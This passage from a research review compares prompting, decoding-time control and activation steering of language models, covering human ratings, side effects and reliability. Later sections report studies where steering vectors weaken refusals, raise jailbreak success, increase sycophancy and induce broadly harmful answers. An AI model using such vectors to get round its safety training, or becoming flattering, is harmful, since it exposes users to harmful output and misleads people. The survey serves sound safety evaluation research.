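| Instruction only | 7.86 | 8.11 | 7.89 | 7.20 | 7.53 |
| Instruction with two examples | 7.72 | 7.69 | 7.72 | 7.04 | 7.55 |
| NeuroLogic | 7.48 | 7.53 | 7.21 | 6.93 | 7.03 |
| FUDGE | 7.35 | 7.49 | 7.14 | 7.18 | 6.97 |
| DExperts | – | – | 7.20 | 6.91 | 6.84 |
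| Re-ranking | 6.56 | 7.67 | 7.16 | 6.75 | 6.75 |
| No control | – | – | 6.79 | 7.08 | 6.76 |

Some form of prompting beat every other automatic method on all five tasks and roughly matched the human baseline. Its text was also at least as fluent as FUDGE's, scoring 7.66 against 7.61 on the toxicity task and 7.44 against 7.10 on sentiment.

On a ten-point scale, raters scored text from a plain instruction higher than text from FUDGE, by 0.51 points for non-toxicity and 0.62 for positive sentiment. These leads are more meaningful than they look because the raters used only a narrow part of the scale. Even the human continuations averaged 7.92 for non-toxicity, only 1.36 points above re-ranking.

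Ashok and Póczos give average standard deviations of 0.43 for non-toxicity and 0.51 for positive sentiment, but these are not confidence intervals and are hard to interpret. If they describe the spread between texts, an average over 50 texts is quite precise and prompting's leads on both tasks are clear. If they describe the uncertainty in a method's average, the leads are only slightly larger than one standard deviation. Prompting also won with two other model families, Falcon and MPT, which makes the result more convincing. The sensationalism task provides little evidence for or against prompting, since the uncontrolled model scored within 0.16 points of the human.

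Prompting did much worse on structural constraints, where software checked the outputs. When asked for exactly five words, the model complied 12 percent of the time with a prompt and 3 percent with NeuroLogic. For exactly two sentences, the figures were 92 and 100 percent. Ashok and Póczos found that people can do these tasks almost perfectly.

The worst failures may be errors in the checking software. All three methods scored 0 percent for "exactly one noun", 0 percent for "exactly two verbs" and 100 percent for "no pronouns". A program that failed to recognise any part of speech would count zero nouns, verbs and pronouns in every text, which would produce these scores. Counting words doesn't require recognising parts of speech, so the failure to write exactly five words is probably real.

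### Why the classifier results looked different

ConGenBench conflicts with Lorandi and Belz's classifier scores mainly on topic control, where the best specialised systems had clearly beaten prompting.

Several differences between the studies could explain this. ConGenBench ran FUDGE and DExperts on a model that was newer than GPT-2 and trained to follow instructions, so a plain request already achieved much of what these methods were meant to add. Its topic task used only world news and let raters apply their ordinary understanding of the term instead of a news dataset's categories. ConGenBench also did not include Prior CTG or GeDi, the two strongest topic systems in the earlier study.

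The change from classifiers to human raters probably mattered too. Re-ranking selects texts using a classifier, so it should do well with human raters if their ratings match the classifier's scores. On the sensationalism task, however, raters gave the re-ranked texts 6.75 and the model's ordinary output 7.08. This is only weak evidence of a mismatch, because the candidate texts may have been too similar for re-ranking to make much difference.

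### Readers notice the vector

The largest human study of steering tests whether readers can perceive its effect. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) steered an uncensored version of Llama 3 8B towards six emotions. They used Reddit comments to compute a mean-difference vector for each emotion, contrasting it with the others. They added these vectors at every layer, at strengths from 0 to 0.35. Higher strengths had often produced incoherent text in preliminary tests.

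The 190 participants were native English speakers who had passed a short test of recognising emotions in text. Each read 48 responses to one prompt, covering six emotions at eight strengths. There were 19 prompts, so ten people rated each text. They scored each text from 0 to 7 for each of the six emotions and for comprehensibility. The study collected over 7,000 ratings. The table shows how strongly readers perceived the target emotion and how comprehensible they found the text.

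| Strength | Anger | Clarity, anger | Disgust | Clarity, disgust | Fear | Clarity, fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 5.91 | 0.75 | 5.83 | 0.85 | 5.79 |
| 0.15 | 1.63 | 5.66 | 1.98 | 5.70 | 2.17 | 5.69 |
| 0.25 | 2.95 | 5.16 | 4.54 | 4.66 | 4.03 | 5.22 |
| 0.35 | 3.10 | 4.10 | 4.86 | 2.77 | 4.80 | 4.11 |

Readers also perceived more joy and sadness, but not more surprise. Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of about 0.15, which barely affects clarity. The emotions are still faint at that setting, with fear averaging only 2.17 out of 7. Raising the strength to 0.25 nearly doubled perceived fear and reduced clarity by about half a point, which seems a better compromise. For disgust, the same increase reduced clarity by a full point.

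The paper's abstract reports effect sizes of 0.616 for disgust and 0.540 for fear. These are values of partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor explains, excluding variation explained by the other factors. The factor here is which emotion the vector targeted, not how strongly the researchers applied the vector.

The effect sizes for steering strength are 0.291 and 0.113, but these average over all six vectors, even though strengthening the joy vector should reduce fear. The interaction between target emotion and strength is more relevant to users, with effect sizes of 0.238 for disgust and 0.179 for fear. Strength affected comprehensibility (0.488) more than it affected any emotion.

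Readers often perceived related emotions as well. At the highest strength, the anger vector raised perceived disgust from 0.70 to 2.68, almost as high as perceived anger. Readers also disagreed a good deal. For the five emotions that responded to steering, the reliability of a single reader's ratings was between 0.24 and 0.43, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Averaging the ratings of ten readers increased it to between 0.71 and 0.87.

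The ratings may partly reflect content instead of tone. When Diallo and colleagues asked for a typical family's day in the 1980s, the unsteered model described spaghetti and board games, while the model steered with the anger vector at 0.2 described a family that couldn't afford a washing machine. The facts changed in this example, although the paper compares style to a filter that leaves them unchanged. The study had no prompted condition, so it can't show whether asking for an angry answer would have worked better.

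### Steering against prompting

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) compared activation steering with prompting and fine-tuning for producing emotional text. Five raters each saw 200 pairs of texts, usually from different methods, and chose the more emotional and the more fluent text in each pair. Prompting with examples won most often for emotion. Steering two middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B came second, ahead of steering every layer and two forms of fine-tuning.

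All five raters were authors of the paper, so they knew what the study was testing and may have recognised the output of particular methods. The paper evaluates only existing methods, so they had no obvious favourite, but independent raters would have been better. Their agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

GPT-4o ranked the methods in much the same order, with larger gaps. It detected the target emotion in 87 percent of texts written with a strong prompt and examples, and in about 75 percent of those written with mid-layer steering. Steering every layer could reach 92 percent, but only at a strength where fluency fell to 2.4 out of 5, compared with 4.6 for the prompt.

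The human ratings did support one advantage of steering in a second experiment, where raters compared texts that the same method had produced at different strengths. Larger steering coefficients consistently made the emotion stronger, while changing the intensity words in a prompt controlled it less dependably. This matters if a user wants slightly more anger instead of as much as possible.

Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025), in *From Passive to Persuasive*, found that steering worked better than prompting for producing empathetic replies. Their method, STAR, identifies the layer and token positions that most affect whether the model chooses an empathetic word, then adds a vector only at those places. Three annotators rated each reply from 1 to 5 on content, fit with the conversation, emotional quality and naturalness. For single replies, the overall averages were 3.53 for STAR, 2.76 for steering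 every layer and position, 2.54 for no control and 2.20 for prompting.

The low score for prompting is a reason to doubt the comparison. In a preliminary test, adding the prompt changed neither sentiment nor perplexity. Chebrolu and colleagues call the conversation partner Mistral 7B Instruct but the steered model only Llama 3.1 8B, so the steered model may have been a base model. STAR seems to have beaten a prompt that didn't work, which is weak evidence of how it would compare with a good prompt on a current chat model.

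The samples were also small, with 10 to 46 replies per condition. STAR's lead over prompting was statistically significant overall and on three of the four scales, but not on emotional quality, the scale closest to empathy. In multi-turn conversations, the averages were 3.44 with steering throughout, 3.21 with prompting and 3.08 without control, but none of the differences was significant.

Human annotators noticed a problem that sentiment scores could miss. In a chat about sledding with roommates, a steered reply told the other person that they had grown up into an amazing person. Annotators gave it 2 out of 5 for naturalness, but a sentiment classifier would probably have rated it highly. In the longer conversations, the share of replies that a classifier labeled positive rose from 33 percent in the baseline to about 78 percent both with and without steering, so the vector can't have caused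 the rise.

Chebrolu and colleagues also tested bargaining dialogues. According to automatic measures, steered buyers were less blunt than prompted ones and thanked the seller more often. They improved the price by an average of 0.52 percent, compared with 0.40 percent for prompted buyers, so the change in manner had little practical effect on price.

### Whether software can stand in for readers

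Diallo and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.776 between human ratings of emotion and those of a small emotion classifier. Their abstract presents this as agreement about text quality, and they conclude that automatic scoring can replace much human work. Because the automatic ratings came from a classifier, the figure doesn't show how well an LLM judge agrees with people.

Averaging also makes the agreement between readers and the classifier look closer than it is. For each emotion, Diallo and colleagues averaged all ratings at each of the eight strengths, then correlated the eight human averages with the eight classifier averages. Two series that both rise tend to correlate strongly. The numbers from 1 to 8, for example, have a correlation of 0.98 with their squares.

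Correlations for individual emotions ranged from 0.985 for disgust to 0.157 for surprise. The correlation for anger was 0.758, although the classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2. Its disgust score for the same texts passed 0.5, so it apparently labeled much of the anger as disgust. A classifier like this can help find the steering strength at which an emotion starts to increase, but the correlation doesn't show that it can score a single text as a person would.

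Agreement between human and LLM judge scores is lower when they are compared text by text. For *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026), 23 people rated 296 AxBench responses from four steering methods and the unsteered model. They used a 0 to 2 scale and almost the same instructions as the LLM judge, Qwen 2.5 32B. The rank correlation between human and judge scores was 0.548 for whether the concept was present, 0.548 for relevance and 0.194 for fluency.

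Xenos and colleagues attribute the low correlation for fluency to a ceiling effect, where most texts get the top score and little variation is left to correlate. People gave 228 of the 296 responses the top score of 2, while the judge gave 175 of them a 1.

An invented example shows how the judge and readers can favor the same method even when their scores for individual texts correlate weakly. Suppose methods A and B write ten texts each. The judge gives a 2 to six of A's texts and two of B's, and a 1 to the rest. Readers give a 2 to everything except two of B's texts, which the judge also gave a 1. Method A has the higher average score with both the judge (1.6 to 1.2) and the readers (2.0 to 1.8). Yet the rank correlation across the 20 texts is only 0.27, because the readers gave a 2 both to the eight texts the judge gave a 2 and to ten of the texts it gave a 1.

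A ceiling effect doesn't fully explain the low correlation between the judge's scores and the readers', however. If the judge had been stricter than the readers but had otherwise agreed with them, the correlation could have reached about 0.45, more than twice the actual figure. This estimate treats every score as either 2 or lower and assumes that the judge gave a 2 to the remaining 121 responses.

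Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the readers. When several people rated the same response, they gave it the same fluency score 71 percent of the time, but so many scores were 2s that they would have agreed about 60 percent of the time by chance. Another 202 responses had only one rater each, so the human scores are too noisy to attribute all the disagreement to the judge.

People and the judge ranked the five conditions identically on AxBench's combined score. Both gave 1.01 to the paper's own method, CCS, which removes from a steering vector the directions that other concepts share. The runner-up, Linear-AcT, scored 0.50 with people and 0.66 with the judge. But the combined score is zero whenever the concept is missing, so the ranking depends heavily on concept presence. The agreement is therefore good evidence that the judge can rank methods by how successfully they insert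 concepts, but much weaker evidence that it can rank them by writing quality.

Judges may be more reliable when the question is simpler. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, asked a judge which of two outputs, one steered and one not, showed more of a concept. On a mixture of text and images, the judge's agreement with people had a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

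Given these results, small differences in fluency on AxBench, such as prompting's slight lead over PSR, are hard to interpret. GPT-4o mini, the judge in that comparison, may assess fluency better than Qwen does, but such a small gap can't be used to predict what readers would prefer.

CCS also lacks human ratings for its most important comparison, the one with prompting. The LLM judge rated prompting higher on AxBench and CCS higher on emotion and personality. The human study can't confirm either result because it included no prompted texts and covered only AxBench.

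The agreement about concepts also depended on the raters' instructions. Xenos and colleagues told them to ignore whether a concept suited the request, because people otherwise marked down the out-of-place insertions that steering is meant to produce on AxBench. Ordinary users get no such instruction, so they would probably like these texts less than the scores suggest.

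## What else changes when a model is steered

Researchers found side effects, such as poorer handling of a dialect, in older control methods well before most of the work on activation steering.

### What detoxification did to minority dialects

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 medium: further training on non-toxic comments, PPLM, GeDi, and a filter that generates ten texts and keeps the least toxic one. They then measured the model's perplexity on non-toxic tweets to see how well it could still predict different kinds of language. Some tweets were in African American English, each paired with an equivalent in White-Aligned English. Others mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

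Detoxification raised perplexity on all these tweets, but much more on those in African American English or with identity mentions. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on White-Aligned English and 4.3 on tweets with identity mentions. The unmodified model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-Aligned English. With strong GeDi detoxification, it was almost 400 times as high. That last ratio probably exaggerates the practical harm, because at its default strength GeDi had nearly infinite perplexity but still produced text that people could rate.

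Those ratings showed the same pattern, though. Crowdworkers compared each method's continuations with plain GPT-2's, using 50 prompts in African American English and 50 in White-Aligned English. All the methods reduced toxicity, but text quality was consistently lower after the African American English prompts, and the detoxified models tended to change the subject. The workers preferred GeDi's text for staying on topic half as often after these prompts as after the White-Aligned English ones.

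Xu and colleagues blame the bias on the training labels. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for toxic language, and many toxic comments mention minority identities because they attack minorities. A classifier trained on such data learns to treat the dialect and the identity words as signs of toxicity. All four methods relied on the same data and showed the bias.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found a similar problem in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They removed web pages with high Perspective scores from its training data. The strictest filter kept only 22 percent of the pages, and the resulting model predicted ordinary text about as well as an unfiltered one a third of its size. They measured the damage as loss, the average negative log-probability per token, on Wikipedia sentences about different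 groups. Filtering created new biases as well as strengthening old ones. Without it, the loss was almost identical for female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised it more for women. Text about Hispanic Americans started with the lowest loss of any ethnic group and had the largest increase.

Automatic toxicity scores can mislead here too. When the strictly filtered model was prompted with tweets, Perspective rated at least one continuation as toxic for 22 percent of the tweets in African American English and 14 percent of those in White-Aligned English. Human raters found no clear difference between the dialects, which fits Perspective's tendency to overrate the toxicity of African American English.

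A small change in loss doesn't prove that a method is fair, either. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter on finished texts accepts at least a share ε of them, it can't raise the loss per token of a document with *n* tokens by more than

−ln(ε)/n

For a filter that accepts a quarter of all texts and a document of 100 tokens, the limit is 0.014, even if the filter's classifier flags every mention of a female actor as toxic. The filter could therefore make texts that mention female actors rare while barely changing the loss.

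A steering vector computed from the same toxicity labels could pick up the same confusion. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), however, used steering to reduce bias against the dialect in six models. Steering did better on every bias measure than LoRA, prompting and a training-free baseline called CAD, and it largely preserved fluency in standard English. The improvement was still partial, and one bias measure, based on log-probabilities, fell by only 7 to 21 percent.

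### Eleven side effects on one curve

SteerScope, a test suite that Yang and colleagues released in October 2026, is the broadest comparison so far of the side effects of steering, prompting and fine-tuning. It covers 23 methods on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The task and its 500 concepts come from AxBench.

The suite has 15 measures. One is how clearly the answer expresses the concept, and three concern other languages and training data. The other eleven measure side effects on relevance, fluency, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness, social bias (two measures), the success of harmful requests and the refusal of harmless ones.

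To combine the eleven measures, Yang and colleagues subtract the steered model's score on each from the unsteered model's, reversing the sign where lower is better. They divide each difference by the length of the measure's scale and average the results into a composite. A composite of 0.10 means the measures worsened by an average of 10% of their scale's length. They repeat this at up to 14 strengths of each adjustable method to produce a trade-off curve for each.

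On both models, any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had a larger composite side effect. The all-layer version of PSR, which is trained to imitate a prompt, had narrowly beaten prompting on AxBench. Here it raised the concept score by 1.20 points out of 2 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Methods that train their intervention generally had better trade-off curves than those that compute it directly from activations, such as mean difference.

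The table compares these methods on 50 text concepts, in English and averaged across Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. All scores are changes from the unsteered model on a scale from 0 to 2. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the main prompt for each concept. The blunt prompt is an order to include the concept even if the answer makes no sense.

| Model and method | Concept gained, English | Other languages | Relevance lost, English | Other languages | Fluency lost, English | Other languages |
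|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, main prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 2B, blunt prompt | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 2B, LoRA | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 2B, PSR at all layers | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 2B, mean difference | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| 9B, main prompt | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
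| 9B, blunt prompt | 1.45 | 1.46 | 0.51 | 0.70 | −0.03 | −0.12 |
| 9B, LoRA | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 9B, PSR at all layers | 1.41 | 1.42 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 9B, mean difference | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Mean difference gives less control than the main prompt and does more damage in every column. PSR gives more control than the main prompt but also does more damage, so choosing between them involves a trade-off. On the 9B model, PSR added far more of the concept than LoRA did, with about the same loss of relevance and fluency.

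These two losses account for only a small part of PSR's composite side effect. On the 9B model they amount to about 10 and 5 percent of their scales. For the composite to reach 0.12, the other nine measures must have fallen by about 13 percentage points on average. This estimate is rough because the relevance and fluency figures come from a smaller set of concepts, but it suggests that AxBench's judge misses most of the harm. Judged by AxBench's scores alone, PSR would look like an improvement on prompting with almost no side effects.

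On the 9B model, the blunt prompt added slightly more of the concept than PSR did, but it lost two and a half times as much relevance. The claim that prompting has the better trade-off therefore applies to well-written prompts. Someone who writes a poor one may do better with PSR.

### What the other languages and smaller samples showed

The concept usually carried over to other languages better than the quality of the rest of the answer did. Of the 13 methods on the 2B model with a large enough effect in English to compare, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages than in English, and 9 lost more fluency. Judged only by the concept score, RePS, the vector trained on preferences, transferred almost perfectly, with a gain of 0.92 in English and 0.89 in the other languages, but its loss of relevance grew from 0.48 to 0.82.

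Yang and colleagues summarise this as retention, the share of the English improvement in AxBench's combined score that remains in the other languages. On the 2B model, retention was 100 percent for the main prompt, 92 percent for both LoRA and PSR, and 46 percent for mean difference. The gap narrowed on the 9B model, to 95 percent for the main prompt, 94 for LoRA, 96 for PSR and 88 for mean difference. High retention can be misleading when the English improvement is small. A linear classifier's direction reached 123 percent on the 9B model, but its gain in English was only 0.21, compared with 1.03 for the main prompt.

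The amount of training data also mattered. With 24 examples per concept instead of 144, PSR improved the 2B model's combined score by 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.12 across samples. Mean difference improved it by 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.04, so the choice of examples affected the score more than steering did. Prompting improved the score by 0.79 without any examples.

### Whether equal weights decide the result

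Averaging eleven measures equally is a judgement about how much each one matters. In SteerScope, for example, social bias counts twice and truthfulness once. One of the two safety measures can also improve while the other worsens, because a model that complies with everything refuses fewer harmless requests but helps with more harmful ones. On the 9B model, rankings by false refusals agreed poorly with most of the other rankings.

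Yang and colleagues tested the choice of weights by drawing a million random sets. For each set, they checked whether any method at any strength had both a higher concept score and a smaller composite side effect than prompting. When all sets of weights were equally likely, no method did in 99.8 percent of draws on the 2B model and 99.9 percent on the 9B model. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, the figures dropped to 88.6 and 92.1 percent.

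Equal weighting therefore doesn't explain the result, although a developer who cares about only one or two side effects might find a steering method that beats prompting in both respects. "Unbeaten" means only that no other method was better in both respects, which may also be true of PSR. Prompting and LoRA each had only one setting in this test, while most steering methods had 14.

Some weak vectors slightly improved the 2B model's score on a general knowledge test, and reversing their direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. Random disturbance would be unlikely to produce this pattern. The concept in the vector seems to interact with the ability being tested, so some side effects depend on which concept is added as well as how strongly.

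### When one safety behaviour moves another

A vector meant to improve one safety behaviour must also be tested for unintended changes to others, which Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) call entanglement in *SteeringSafety*. They tested five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using 18 datasets. The goals were to reduce two kinds of hallucination (contradicting a supplied text and inventing facts), reduce explicit and implicit bias, and weaken refusals to simulate an attack.

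Their measure of entanglement is the square root of the average squared change over the *n* datasets outside the target:

entanglement = √[(1/n) · Σ (steered score − original score)²]

If one of ten datasets changes by 30 percentage points and the others don't change, the result is about 9.5 points. Squaring makes one large change count for more than several small ones. It also makes improvements count as much as losses, so a high score means that a method is unpredictable, but not necessarily harmful.

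Weakening refusals was the easiest goal. Two methods achieved more than half of the possible change on Llama and Qwen. No method achieved 20 percent of the possible change in reducing bias, perhaps because the models already did well, and success against hallucination varied greatly between models. Siu and colleagues don't conclude that harmful steering is generally easier than helpful steering. They left out the opposite goal, strengthening refusals, because earlier work had found that it makes models refuse everything.

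Steering barely affected reasoning, with entanglement below 2 percent in every case, so a developer who tested only reasoning would have missed nearly all of the changes. The largest were in social behaviour, such as flattering the user or prolonging a conversation, and in moral and political judgement. Social behaviour got worse by up to 76 percent. Weakening refusals lowered scores for commonsense morality by up to 26 percent on one model but had little effect on another. Steering against hallucination moved political answers by as much as 28 percent to the left or 25 percent to the right, depending on the model.

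Two safeguards reduced entanglement. The first discards any setting that changes the next-token probabilities too much on ordinary requests. Without it, entanglement often more than doubled. The second, conditional steering, adds the vector only when the prompt's activations resemble those of the prompts it is meant for. For refusals, conditional steering kept the full effect with about as little entanglement as the first safeguard allowed. It worked badly for bias, because the test questions were too similar to ordinary requests for the condition to separate them. On Llama, conditional steering against hallucination still left the model partly jailbroken, and its answers were much more biased and less moral.

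The main comparison in *SteeringSafety* doesn't include prompting or fine-tuning, so it can't show how much of the entanglement is specific to steering. Siu and colleagues cite earlier findings that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety and that training on human feedback can increase flattery. They also limited each answer to 64 tokens, so their results may miss behaviour that develops over a longer reply.

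### Forecasting side effects before steering

Testing every vector against every behaviour takes a lot of computation, so it would be useful to predict which side effects are likely. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured side effects on a large scale and then tried to predict them. They computed a mean-difference vector for each of 67 behaviours, from concise answers to detecting harmful intent. In each of three models (Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B), about 50 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were computed for.

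For each of these vectors, they generated answers to 96 prompts at five strengths, all below the level at which the text broke down. An LLM judge scored every answer for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. The slope of each behaviour's score against steering strength is one entry in a table of side effects, which took about 128,000 answers per model to fill.

Between a third and a half of all pairings of a vector with another behaviour showed a statistically significant effect, so a typical vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007. About 64 percent of the variation followed a single pattern, in which vectors made answers more elaborate or more terse. Explanation length, initiative and step-by-step help tended to rise and fall together.

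This pattern may not be specific to steering. A prompt that asks for thorough answers would presumably also produce longer explanations and more initiative. Ong and colleagues checked answers from the unsteered models, where the strongest pattern explained only 9 to 10 percent of the variation, but they had not prompted those models to behave differently. Answers from models prompted for the same behaviours would have been a better control.

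Ordinary cosine similarity, which is high when two steering vectors point the same way, explained at most 19 percent of the variation in side effects, although researchers often assume that dissimilar vectors won't interfere. It is the same in both directions, so it can't capture side effects that depend on which vector is applied. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26 percent had effects with opposite signs. Similarity to the refusal direction showed no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusals, so a low value is not evidence that a vector is safe.

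Their own forecast treats the two behaviours differently:

forecast effect of A on B = (W v_A) · r_B

Here v_A is the steering vector for A. The matrix *W* estimates how a change at the steered layer appears a few layers later, and r_B is a linear classifier that detects B at that later layer. Both come from unsteered answers. Suppose v_A is (1, 0), *W* turns it into (0.2, 0.9), and r_B is (−0.5, 1). The dot product of v_A and r_B is −0.5, which predicts less of B. Applying *W* to v_A first gives 0.8, which predicts more of B.

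For vectors not used to build the forecast, the rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Measurements repeated on different prompts correlated with each other at 0.83 to 0.91, so the forecast misses much of what is consistent across prompts. Among the tenth of side effects predicted to be largest, the forecast got the direction right 68 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common direction.

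Ong and colleagues' claim that side effects are largely predictable seems too strong, because the method gets the direction of the most important ones wrong at least a fifth of the time. The results also cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the classifiers could detect well. A developer could reasonably use the forecast to decide which behaviours to test first, but not to skip the tests. There is also some doubt about the measurements, because blind human ratings reproduced the main LLM judge's ordering for only four of 15 prominent behaviours, although a second LLM judge agreed closely with it.

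### Weakened refusals and broad misalignment

Steering a model towards a behaviour with no obvious connection to safety can make it easier or harder to jailbreak, and the behaviour's name seems to be a poor guide to which. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) compared the success of jailbreak attempts with and without steering towards several behaviours. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made the attempts more successful, as one might expect of a more agreeable model. A vector for cooperating with other AI systems made them less successful, which is harder to explain.

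The more alarming possibility is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering a normal model with a vector that captures the effect of such training makes it misbehave in the same way. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests from two benchmarks, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI, that received a harmful and coherent answer. The fine-tuned models had learned from examples of insecure code.

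| Model | StrongREJECT: original | Fine-tuned | Steered | HEx-PHI: original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 | 0.3 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 26.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 28.7 | 35.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 | 4.3 | 32.7 | 62.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 15.3 |
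| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 | 4.3 | 8.0 | 34.0 |

Steering produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning in all 12 comparisons. On Gemma and Llama, fine-tuning changed StrongREJECT scores little or not at all, but the vector derived from it still changed them. A developer who checks only a model's weights would miss this risk, because the vector is applied while the model runs.

The benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so these rates mainly measure how far refusals had weakened. The original sense of emergent misalignment also includes bad behaviour in answers to open, innocent questions, and a model can show this behaviour while still refusing direct requests for harm. The evidence for broad misalignment is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests, although the harmful answers covered many subjects besides code.

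Vectors from secure fine-tuning had no comparable effect, so the results don't show that steering is dangerous whatever the vector contains. But a low rate of harmful answers doesn't always mean that a model is safe. When Cao and colleagues steered too strongly, the rate fell because the answers had become incoherent. Without a check for coherence, an evaluator could mistake this for a return to safety.

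### Steering against fine-tuning and decoding-time control

The evidence that steering has worse side effects than fine-tuning is mixed. In the misalignment study, the steered models did worse, but the steering strength was adjustable, while each fine-tuned model had only one version. A stronger vector can exaggerate what fine-tuning taught. In SteerScope, however, PSR balanced concept, relevance and fluency better than LoRA did on the 9B model. In the dialect study, steering reduced bias more than LoRA did. Side effects seem to depend more on the particular vector and adapter than on whether the method is steering or fine-tuning, and the case for steering is weakest with simple mean-difference vectors.

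There is even less evidence about the side effects of decoding-time control. SteerScope, *SteeringSafety*, the forecasting study and the misalignment study include no method such as FUDGE, GeDi or DExperts. A method that changes only the logits can't disturb the model's internal processing of a prompt, but it can still have side effects. If DExperts raises the probability of cheerful words at every step, it will also do so when the model is solving an equation or responding to a request it might refuse.

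The closest to a matched comparison is the 2021 test in which Xu and colleagues ran further training, filtering, GeDi and PPLM on GPT-2 medium with the same prompts. All four methods produced worse text after prompts in African American English, and raters judged the text from every method except further training to be less fluent than plain GPT-2's. PPLM is the only one of the four that changes activations, but its changes vary from token to token, so it is a poor stand-in for a fixed vector. Running GeDi and DExperts through SteerScope's eleven tests, at a range of strengths and on the same Gemma models, would be a much better comparison.

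## Whether the effect survives new prompts, tasks and models

Most results so far are averages over prompts similar to the ones that produced the vector. A developer can't choose what users type, so it also matters how much the effect varies between inputs and whether it holds on other tasks and models.

### Reversed inputs behind a positive average

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, steered two early chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as sycophancy and corrigibility (willingness to accept changes to one's own goals). They computed a mean-difference vector for each trait and measured, for each question,

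m = logit(answer with the trait) − logit(answer without it)

They repeated this at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope is positive if the vector works as intended on that question and negative if it has the opposite effect. Slopes varied widely for every trait, and on several datasets almost half were negative.

An average can hide questions on which steering has the opposite of its intended effect. Suppose a vector is meant to make a model choose the cautious answer to ten questions, and *m* starts at 0 for each, so both answers have a probability of 50 percent. The vector raises *m* by 2 on seven questions and lowers it by 1.5 on the other three. The average change is +0.95, but the cautious answer now has a probability of 88 percent on seven questions and 18 percent on three. A second vector that raised *m* by 0.95 on every question would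 have the same average, but the model would prefer the cautious answer on all ten.

The count of reversed questions can also mislead, because it ignores the size of the change and can include questions where the model still picks the same answer. A vector with no consistent effect would reverse about half the questions by chance, so a rate near 50 percent may mean the vector is useless rather than harmful. On some datasets, however, Tan and colleagues found two separate clusters of questions, one of which moved the wrong way, and random variation around zero would not produce that pattern.

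Part of the variation came from the answer letters, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the training data so that the answer showing the trait was A as often as B. The corrigibility vector worked better when that answer was B, and a self-awareness vector worked better when it was A.

They also tested the vectors with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Vectors that worked well with the original prompts usually worked with the new ones (rank correlations were 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), but the average effect was weaker. The vectors tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, although this relationship was weak. Even so, the pattern is a concern for a safety tool, which is most useful when something in the prompt has changed the model's behaviour.

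### Warning signs in the training activations

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for ways to predict these failures. They tested Llama 2 7B on 36 datasets of the same kind. Steering shifted the model the wrong way on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3 to 50 percent by dataset.

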